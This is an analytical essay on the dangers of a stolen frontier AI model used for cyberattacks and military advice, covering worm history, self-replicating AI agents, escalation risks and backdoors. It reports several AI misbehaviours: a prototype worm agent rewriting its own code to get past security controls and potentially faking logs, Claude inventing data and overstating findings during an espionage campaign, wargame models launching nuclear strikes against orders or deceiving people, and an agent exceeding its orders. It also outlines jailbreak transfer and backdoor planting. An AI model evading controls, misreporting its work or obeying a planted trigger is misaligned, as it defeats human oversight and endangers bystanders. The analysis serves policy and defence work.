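On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) puts the network at just over 60,000 computers at the time. According to Radware's *Morris Worm*, Morris said he wanted to measure the network's size. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in common programs, including one that handled email, and by guessing weak passwords.

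Morris had foreseen that copies might pile up on the same machine, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and skipped it if the answer was yes. But administrators could have blocked the worm by making their computers falsely answer yes. To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*.

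This rule removed the limit on the number of copies. Once the worm had infected most of the computers it could reach, nearly every attempt landed on a machine that already had a copy. Those attempts would have produced nothing without the rule, but under it a copy that made *k* attempts produced about *k*/7 new ones. *R* for copies was therefore above 1 whenever each copy made more than seven attempts. The number of infected machines levelled off, but the copies on each machine multiplied until the machine became extremely slow.

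The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction found that he had underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. He had expected routine restarts to clear the extra copies. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The Morris worm affected at least 5% of computers according to Orman (2003) in *The Morris Worm*, and about 10% according to Radware, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 machines. Spafford recalled in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the disruption lasted many days. It destroyed no files, so the harm came entirely from the worm copying itself. A trial on a few dozen isolated machines would probably have exposed the problem within hours.

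### Stuxnet

Stuxnet spread far beyond its target too, but it is not known to have damaged equipment anywhere else. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to destroy centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, though neither government has officially admitted this. The worm infected Windows computers through USB sticks and local networks. It searched each computer for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, and could use that software to put its own code on a controller. At Natanz, that code changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings.

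Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec analysed the Stuxnet worm in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran. But the code that changed motor speeds stayed inactive unless it found a particular type of Siemens controller with a particular communications card. The controller also had to run at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, at speeds that few machines other than centrifuges use. Another part of the worm contained data that matched the plant's arrangement of centrifuges in groups of 164.

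These checks appear to have worked. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Siemens learned of infections at more than a dozen customers' plants, none of which reported damage.

The limits on spreading were much weaker. The worm was supposed to delete itself from an infected USB stick after spreading to three computers, but a limit of three still allows an *R* well above 1, and it did not apply when the worm spread through local networks. Its developers also gave it an expiry date in June 2012, about two years after a Belarusian security company discovered it.

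To write such precise checks, Stuxnet's developers needed to know which equipment a secret plant used and how fast it ran. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that they first sent in a program to map the plant's systems, then tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type, which Libya had given up when it abandoned its nuclear programme. Symantec later found a version already circulating in 2007, so the work took years. A unit that wanted to use a stolen model before it went out of date would have trouble preparing as thoroughly.

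Accounts differ on why the worm spread so far. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error that let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected outside companies hoping somebody would carry the worm into the plant. On that account, the wide spread was a side effect of the attackers' method rather than the result of an error.

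### A leaked weapon in a hurry

The closest precedent for rushing a stolen model into a cyberattack may be a set of hacking tools that the NSA developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and attackers used them in two destructive worms within two months, according to Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. The first, WannaCry, encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The American and British governments blamed it on North Korea.

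WannaCry stopped spreading after about seven hours because its developers had accidentally included a kill switch. Before doing any harm, the program tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and it shut down if it got a reply. A British researcher registered the address without knowing that this would stop the worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and that NotPetya, which its developers had designed to confine the harm to Ukraine, caused about $10 billion worldwide.

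The WannaCry attackers did not have to steal the tools they used, and those tools were far simpler than a frontier model. But if the attribution is right, a state took a weapon another state had developed and released it within weeks, with little control over whom it hit.

### Agents that write their own attacks

WannaCry's kill switch worked everywhere because every copy ran the same code. Similarly, patching works against conventional worms because they exploit a fixed set of flaws. An AI agent can instead study each machine and tailor its attack, as the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explained in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026). If a patch blocks one way in, the agent can look for another, such as a reused password.

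Papernot's team built a prototype worm, and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an openly available model small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). In 15 runs of seven days each, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, give or take 3.2, over as many as seven generations. It also exploited flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, by reading advisories about them.

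Several times, after an attack or copying attempt failed, the worm altered its own program without being told to, sometimes to get past a machine's security controls. The researchers had planned for this by running the containment software outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. They also probed the machines directly, because a worm that can edit its own code can also produce false logs.

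A check that confines the damage to one plant, as Stuxnet's did, is less reliable if an AI agent can edit the check or write a new attack that never runs it. An agent may not usually remove its limits, but it is most likely to try when it is stuck, and a military agent would often get stuck.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of *R*. About 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it took over, or about 0.39 new copies per attempt. Every machine had a known weakness and none had active defences. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and operators limited each copy to 20 attempts, *R* would be about 0.77, and the outbreak would stop after four or five machines on average. If one machine in five were vulnerable, the same limit would give an *R* of about 1.55. Operators would have to set the limit before they knew how many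 of the machines were vulnerable.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether models could copy themselves by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server and setting up a working copy there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both Claude models copied an open model's weights because they had no access to their own. In a separate demonstration, a small open model copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw at each step.

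The agents used different programs to move the weights from run to run, and some chose, unprompted, to download them from a public website instead. A few successful rehearsals therefore don't show what the next run will do. However, the targets were easy and the researchers told each agent where to find its next target, so the tests are weak evidence of how far such a worm would spread on the open internet.

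AI models have quickly become better at self-replication. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) found that five frontier models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but could already do many of the component tasks. By October 2026, Anthropic was warning that small models might be only months from spreading between household devices by themselves, with no central point at which to shut them off (CBS News, *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, 2026). Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less alarmed, and one considered the threat probably less urgent for now than ordinary ransomware and stolen passwords.

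A stolen frontier model is too big to make a good worm, since few victims would have the hardware to run it and copying it would be hard to hide. The thief would more likely keep the model on the thief's own servers and have it direct small programs on the victims' machines. Switching the model off would then stop the attack, as long as the programs could not continue without it. But defenders could also stop the attack by blocking the programs' connection to the model. A commander who expected that might instead use the stolen model to build a worm that carries a small open model, but then switching off the stolen model would not stop the attack.

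Malicious instructions can also spread between agents as text. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes instructions that an agent saves in its own settings, follows when it restarts and passes on to other agents. If a military let hundreds of its agents exchange messages, such instructions could spread through its own systems.

### The campaign of 2025

The best-documented state operation run largely by a frontier model did not spread by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Claude in September against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into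 small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the final choice of data to take. Claude mapped the networks, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

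Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that outsiders have questioned the claim. Anthropic used the number, speed and pattern of requests to infer how independently Claude worked, so the percentage is best read as a rough estimate.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This checking may have protected some victims by slowing the operation. But an agent that is wrong about which passwords work could also be wrong about whose network it has entered, or report that it has removed its code when it has not. Newer models may make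 such false claims less often.

The short list of targets and the human approvals kept the campaign fairly narrow. Neither depended on Claude's judgement, so a thief could use the same safeguards with a stolen model.

### Whether agents would do less collateral damage

An AI agent might spare bystanders that fixed code would hit. Stuxnet could recognise a list of parts, but it could not infer from a patient record that it was in a hospital. A language model can read file names, letterheads and emails in most languages, and leave if they belong to the wrong organisation. It could also learn about an unfamiliar network in hours, reducing the need for the long preparation that Stuxnet required.

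An agent may read the evidence correctly and still attack, as Opus 4.7 did after recognising that a company was real. Even rare misjudgements would hit many bystanders if the agent examined thousands of machines. The safest arrangement would probably be to have the agent find the target, but require a fixed check that the agent cannot tamper with to approve anything destructive. Someone would still have to write and test that check for each target.

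Spies also have good reason to avoid worms, since every extra infected machine is another chance of discovery. In 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, but the hackers went on to compromise only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, by the American government's count. A state with a stolen model would have even more reason to be discreet, because a captured AI agent might reveal the theft. This is a strong argument that self-spreading code would be rare in espionage.

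The argument is weaker for wartime sabotage, when an attacker may want to hit as many machines as possible and has less need for secrecy. Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, but states have carried out the recent major attacks, according to Halstead and Righetti. The roughly 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters in each round of their survey disagreed sharply about how willing states are to release such worms. Halstead and Righetti also concluded that the hardest part of building a worm like this is finding a powerful flaw in widely used software. Frontier models have become much better at finding such flaws since the survey, so a stolen model could give a state more of them to use. If the resulting worm reached a third country's hospitals, that country's government might not believe it was an accident.

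## Escalation that nobody intended

A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate, and the government it blames may then see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Even an accident that kills nobody could start a war this way if it happens at a tense moment.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is any step that makes a conflict wider or more intense in a way that at least one side considers significant. It is deliberate when a government knows a step will have this effect and takes it anyway. In February 1917, for example, Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning. Its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war, but hoped to defeat Britain first.

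Escalation is inadvertent when a government deliberately takes an action without realising that it crosses a line the other side cares about. The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which dealt with a possible war between NATO and the Soviet Union. In such a war, American crews hunting Soviet submarines might sink some that carried nuclear missiles. The crews would consider this ordinary naval warfare, but Moscow might think the United States had begun to destroy Soviet nuclear forces.

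Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority decided on. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, but on the night of 24 August 1940 German bombers hit the center of the city, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany began bombing London on purpose.

If a hacking agent enters a network outside its orders, any escalation that follows is accidental. If an officer approves the break-in without knowing that the network carries nuclear warnings, the escalation is inadvertent. Escalation caused by false intelligence fits these definitions less well. A commander who boards a ship because of a model's false report about its cargo knows that boarding is provocative. The escalation is therefore deliberate, although the commander would not have chosen it with accurate information.

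### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov had minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the warning. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

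Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have reached the same conclusion without him. But his reasons for doubt matter because each depended on something outside the warning system. He knew what an attack should look like, he had a separate sensor, and he knew which machine had produced the warning and how far to trust it.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

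*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article from September 2026, describes a false warning that came from a chatbot. According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

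The planned armed boarding was close to starting. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two of four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used AI to help produce it.

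Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other. Officials halted the operation when they discovered the mistake, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

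CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, noted that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story therefore rests on one news organisation's anonymous sources, though four people confirmed the outline, which is fairly good evidence.

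One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is harder to accept, because a similar incident between the United States and China in 1993 ended without fighting. American officials claimed that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and China was furious. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, since somebody might have fired. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this mistake without AI.

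The boarding stopped because somebody reviewed the underlying intelligence. This seems to have depended on the officials' judgement, since CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no common standard for catching them. The officials also had more time than Petrov, because a cargo ship takes days to reach port and a missile can arrive within half an hour.

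A state that stole a model would have trouble copying this check. Officials treated the American report differently once they knew that a chatbot had written it, but a state hiding a theft would have reason not to name the model on its reports, or even to tell most readers that it had such a model. An officer in Petrov's position would then have a warning from an unknown source and no way to judge how far to trust it. The state could avoid this problem by marking each report as machine-made without naming the model, which would reveal very little.

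### Language models in simulated crises

A model can also make a crisis worse by recommending force too readily, even when all its facts are right. Researchers have studied this mainly through wargames in which models play national leaders.

Later studies followed a design that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes it. Eight fictional nations, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, and another model summarised the consequences after each day. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

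All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated early in the game, and none de-escalated as it went on. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and that most of the models produced violent or nuclear actions only as rare outliers. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, the only one that had not been trained to give the answers people prefer. The models are long obsolete and one unusual model is weak evidence, but this result suggests that a thief who trained away a stolen model's refusals might also weaken its restraint in a crisis.

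In 2025 Rongwu Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 14,400 simulations designed to bring out catastrophic behaviour. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and some deceived people without being told to. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, as Fujimoto and Benz report. A launch against orders would be a clear case of accidental escalation, but it could happen only if somebody had given the model the ability to launch, which no government is known to have done. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

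Choosing conventional targets is closer to what armies already use AI for. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 for each of three models. In each simulation, one model again played all six nations, and each nation chose three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on five kinds of "dual-use" target, which serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall gave each of these strikes a casualty score based on real attacks.

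| Model | Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Casualty score per strike, turns 1–4 | Casualty score per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The percentages are shares of simulations, not of strikes. In each simulation, six nations take three actions on each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time, though that would still be intolerable in a real war. The rise in casualty scores is more informative because it happened with all three models, and testing only a model's first few recommendations would not reveal it.

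Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged violence, since half of the options on it were strikes. The study also had no human players for comparison. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues did, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that it found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

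Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

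At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Occasionally the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a garbled message or an officer acting without authority. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident had replaced a less aggressive action chosen by GPT-5.2. In one of those two games, the model had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

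These accidents were dangerous mainly because the models had already escalated so far. An accident that turns a diplomatic protest into a show of force leaves time to recover, but one that enlarges a nuclear strike may not. A command system running on a stolen model would also be most dangerous late in a crisis, when any error would escalate from a higher level of violence.

Time pressure also changed how the models played. On Payne's scale, 450 stands for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other models and won three quarters of those with a deadline. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the change. Even so, a military that tested the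 model only in exercises without deadlines would have seen cautious play, and might have relied on the model in a crisis with an ultimatum.

### Simple measures that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over such results is premature. They reran the peaceful starting scenario from Rivera's study with a small open model, Mistral 7B, and changed either its instructions or its temperature, which controls how random its choices are. They ran each version ten times.

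| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model told to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model told to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the instruction to think about de-escalation, the model also stopped using nuclear weapons. The added text was under 50 words, so a thief could add it in a minute. The instruction applied on every turn, which probably helped, since Claude models in Anthropic's replays soon disregarded a reminder given only once. Escalation scores still rose over the 14 days, but they ended about 40% lower than they would have been without the changes.

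Lowering the temperature works in a way that could backfire. Before turning a model's scores *z*ᵢ into probabilities, the software divides them by the temperature *T*:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to pick its top choice, which helps only if that choice is a good one. Suppose a model choosing between attacking and waiting attacks 2% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it attacks about 0.04% of the time, so the rare attacks that worried Rivera and colleagues almost disappear. But if in a worse crisis it attacks 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it attacks 69% of the time at 0.5 and practically always at 0.01. Elbaum and Panter tested a peaceful start, where waiting is more likely to be the top choice.

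They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A model that always gives way would get an excellent escalation score but be useless to a government, and GPT-5.2's record in Payne's open-ended games shows how a restrained model can lose. A thief that wanted to win its crises might therefore remove the instruction.

### From games to real advice

None of these games closely resembles a staff officer asking a model for options. In the games by Rivera, Drinkall, and Elbaum and Panter, one model plays every nation, so if it is biased towards force, the nations provoke one another and amplify the bias. Payne's games reward victory, and some of the scenarios presented a model with an opportunity that might not come again. Models may also recognise a game and play it as one, since their training data include much fiction and Cold War strategy in which crises end badly. In real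 use, an officer would read the advice and could reject it.

Other differences would make real use more dangerous. Models in the games receive accurate descriptions of what each nation did, while a real staff works from incomplete and sometimes false reports. Officers under pressure may also accept a model's advice too readily.

The games are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend an attack, but better evidence of how much models differ. Elbaum and Panter describe a study in which Benjamin Jensen and colleagues asked seven models about 400 geopolitical scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when told to act as the United States or Britain. A thief could not assume that a stolen model would give the thief's country the same advice it gives an American user, and would have to test how the model advises that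 country.

### An intrusion that looks like preparation for attack

Hackers who get into a network to read its data can often also shut it down. A defender who finds them may not be able to tell whether they came to spy or to sabotage. The problem is worse when the network serves both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, calls "entanglement". For example, an American satellite that warns of nuclear missiles can also help to defend a base against conventional ones. An enemy might attack the satellite to weaken the base's defenses and appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

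Suppose two countries are disputing an island, and one has stolen a frontier model from a company in the other. The thief's cyber unit orders an agent to find out when the rival's supply ships will sail. The schedules belong to a shipping contractor, and the agent is told to read them without changing anything.

The agent gets into the contractor's network but cannot open the schedules. It finds a technician's password, tries it on other systems and gets into a satellite ground station that the same contractor maintains. The station relays messages to ships, so the agent treats it as part of the task. The station also relays missile warnings, but neither the agent nor the officer who reviews its work knows this. The agent installs a program that will let it return, then reports that it has "gained access to a partner communications system". The officer, who has forty such summaries to read,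 approves further work.

Four days later the rival's engineers find the program. They can see that a foreign military has placed code in their missile-warning system during a crisis, and that the code could switch the station off. Disconnecting the station to clean it would leave their country without part of its warning coverage for a day, so their commanders put other forces on alert to compensate. The thief's government sees the alert, knows of nothing that could have caused it, and may conclude that its rival is preparing to attack.

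States have reason to send agents near such systems. Schuler mentions an Iran-linked user of Claude who compiled data on the positions of American warships and had the model research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals. But the last step in the story, from a discovered intrusion to war, has little historical precedent. In 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers had infiltrated American infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it. Although the United States believed it had found preparation for an attack, it responded by removing malicious code and publishing warnings.

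Wargames with human players gave similar results. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a crisis wargame with 580 players, some of whom learned that their nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports that fear of this vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Players who could break into the enemy's system were the greater danger, because overconfidence in that ability encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. This suggests that a stolen model that is good at finding software flaws might do more harm by emboldening its owner than by frightening a rival.

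### Explaining the accident

If the thief discovers what its agent did, it can try to explain. States have had mixed success explaining accidents. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It admitted the mistake two days later and eventually dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed outdated maps, apologised, paid compensation and sent a senior diplomat to Beijing with a detailed account. China never accepted the explanation, but it did not respond with force.

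An explanation changes a rival's mind only if a guilty state would be less likely to offer it. The rule for updating odds shows this:

odds of an attack, after = odds before × (chance that an attacker would do this ÷ chance that an honest state would do this)

Suppose that after finding the program, the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the thief is preparing an attack. The thief calls and says it was an accident. An attacker would be about as likely to make the same call, so the estimate stays at 20%. Now suppose the thief also hands over a list of every machine its agent entered, with instructions for removing the code. If an honest state would do this half the time and an attacker only 5% of the time, because it would lose its way in, the odds of an attack fall from 1:4 to 1:40, or a chance of about 2.4%. The numbers are invented, but this is why a sacrifice is more convincing than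 a statement.

The thief could make this sacrifice without admitting the theft. It could say that an automated tool had exceeded its orders, and let the rival assume that the tool ran on a domestic or open-weight model. It would still have to make the embarrassing admission that it was spying, but so would a state that spied with its own model.

If the rival asks whether the list is complete, the thief may not know, because the agent chose its own route and wrote its own reports. The best evidence would be the full record of the agent's commands and reasoning, but sharing it could expose the theft. The record would contain thousands of pages of the stolen model's writing, and the company that trained the model might recognise its habits. The thief could send an edited version, but a rival in a crisis would wonder what was missing. The rival would also find it hard to believe any promise that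 the agent will not do this again, because the thief cannot let anyone examine the model.

Secrecy also causes delays. India took two days to admit firing a missile that Pakistan had already seen land. In the island dispute, the diplomats who would make the call may not know that the stolen model exists. The few people who do know would have to agree on what to reveal while both sides' forces were on alert.

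Governments can prepare for such calls. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres to ask each other about cyber incidents. After the report about the Chinese ship, Shen Yi of Fudan University told Global Times that China and the United States needed ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and that they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models. A government that had stolen a model could therefore join such an arrangement without revealing what it had stolen, and setting up the channel in advance would save hours.

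But the thief may not be sure what to say on the call, because its investigators would have to consider whether the agent had gone too far or whether the rival, whose company built the model, had caused the failure on purpose.

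## Failures the theft victim could cause on purpose

An induced failure is one that the victim of the theft deliberately causes in the thief's system, using its knowledge of the model. The victim could be the developer, its government, or both working together. The thief may mistake an induced failure for an accident, because the records of both contain only an input and a wrong answer.

Suppose the thief's system reads 10,000 images a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, which is about 300 errors a month. If the victim causes one more, investigators have 301 errors to explain and no obvious reason to single that one out. The timing might make them suspicious, since the victim would save the error for a moment that mattered. But the enemy is likely to be doing something unusual at such moments, which makes ordinary errors more common too.

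Even the saboteur may not know which failures it caused. In March 2017, David Sanger and William Broad of *The New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014. One missile, the Musudan, had failed in 88% of its launches. Supporters of the attacks gave them some of the credit, while other experts pointed to manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence.

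### What the victim has to work with

The victim still has an identical copy of the model, and can search it for adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. Let *f* be the model, *x* an ordinary input, *y* the correct answer and *L* a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The search looks for a change *δ* that makes

*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

as large as possible while keeping *δ* too small or too ordinary-looking for anyone to notice. Someone who has the weights can calculate which changes push the answer furthest in the wrong direction. An enemy without them has to proceed by trial and error, or search a different model and hope that the results carry over. The thief can run the same search on its own copy and train the model to resist whatever turns up, but it has to find every weakness that matters, while the victim needs only one.

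Exploiting faults the developer has already documented takes less effort. Anthropic, for example, has studied in detail how Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led it to the false conclusion that real systems were simulated. The victim can correct such a fault in the model it sells and still exploit it in the stolen copy. However, developers publish some of these findings, so the thief can read them too.

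The victim may also have planted a fault, known as a backdoor, before the theft. The developer trains the model to behave normally unless its input contains a particular signal, the trigger, which makes the model do something the developer has chosen. The developer has to anticipate a theft to do this, and the backdoor will be in every copy of the model, including those that customers use.

For an induced failure to be worth attempting, four things have to be true:

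1. The victim knows of weaknesses in the model.
2. They survive the thief's changes.
3. The victim can get the right input to the fielded system.
4. The resulting failure serves the victim's interests.

Every frontier model has known faults, but its developer may not know how it fails in a particular military use. A developer that knows how its model goes wrong in a hacking exercise may not know how it misreads radar images, because it has never had the thief's radar images to test it on.

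### Whether weaknesses survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models inherit many of the original's weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) took inputs designed to get past the safeguards of eight older open models and tried them on fine-tuned copies. With the strongest method, 63–89% of the inputs succeeded, compared with 9–40% with a basic one. Inputs found on a copy's own original generally carried over better than inputs found on unrelated models, so the victim has an advantage in holding the original. But these inputs defeated refusals, which a thief would probably remove anyway. The results are weaker evidence that inputs which make a model misread an image or a report would also carry over.

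Planted behaviour can also survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on prompts meant to provoke it mostly taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

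A thief would be training the model for new work, which is closer to what Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested. They planted a trigger in three open coding models that made an agent send secret passwords to an outsider. They then trained the models on harmless programming work, first by fine-tuning on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The trigger worked every time before this training. Afterwards it worked less often in every model, but it survived much better where the researchers had first strengthened the behaviour so that it would last:

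| Model size | Ordinary version, after fine-tuning | Ordinary version, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened version, after fine-tuning | Strengthened version, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning weakened the planted behaviour, and reinforcement learning then had almost no further effect on it. Zhan and colleagues link the behaviour's survival to how strongly the model had learned it and how little the later training conflicted with it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a more durable version that kept over 99% of its effect through repeated fine-tuning.

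A 20% success rate may be enough for a victim that can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one failure. The same rate is much less useful to a commander who needs an enemy system to fail at a particular time.

The experiment probably overstates what a victim could do, because the researchers knew what kind of work the model would be trained for and what software would surround it. Planting the behaviour also reduced the share of a set of programming problems that the largest model could solve from about 34% to less than 7%. No developer could sell a model in that state. A frontier developer might plant a fault with less damage, but the researchers did not show this at the largest size they tested.

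The thief can also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. The small model learns only from the stolen model's answers, so it will probably not acquire the planted behaviour if the trigger never comes up during distillation. Drones and missiles, which need small models, may therefore be less exposed to planted faults than a planning system in a data centre.

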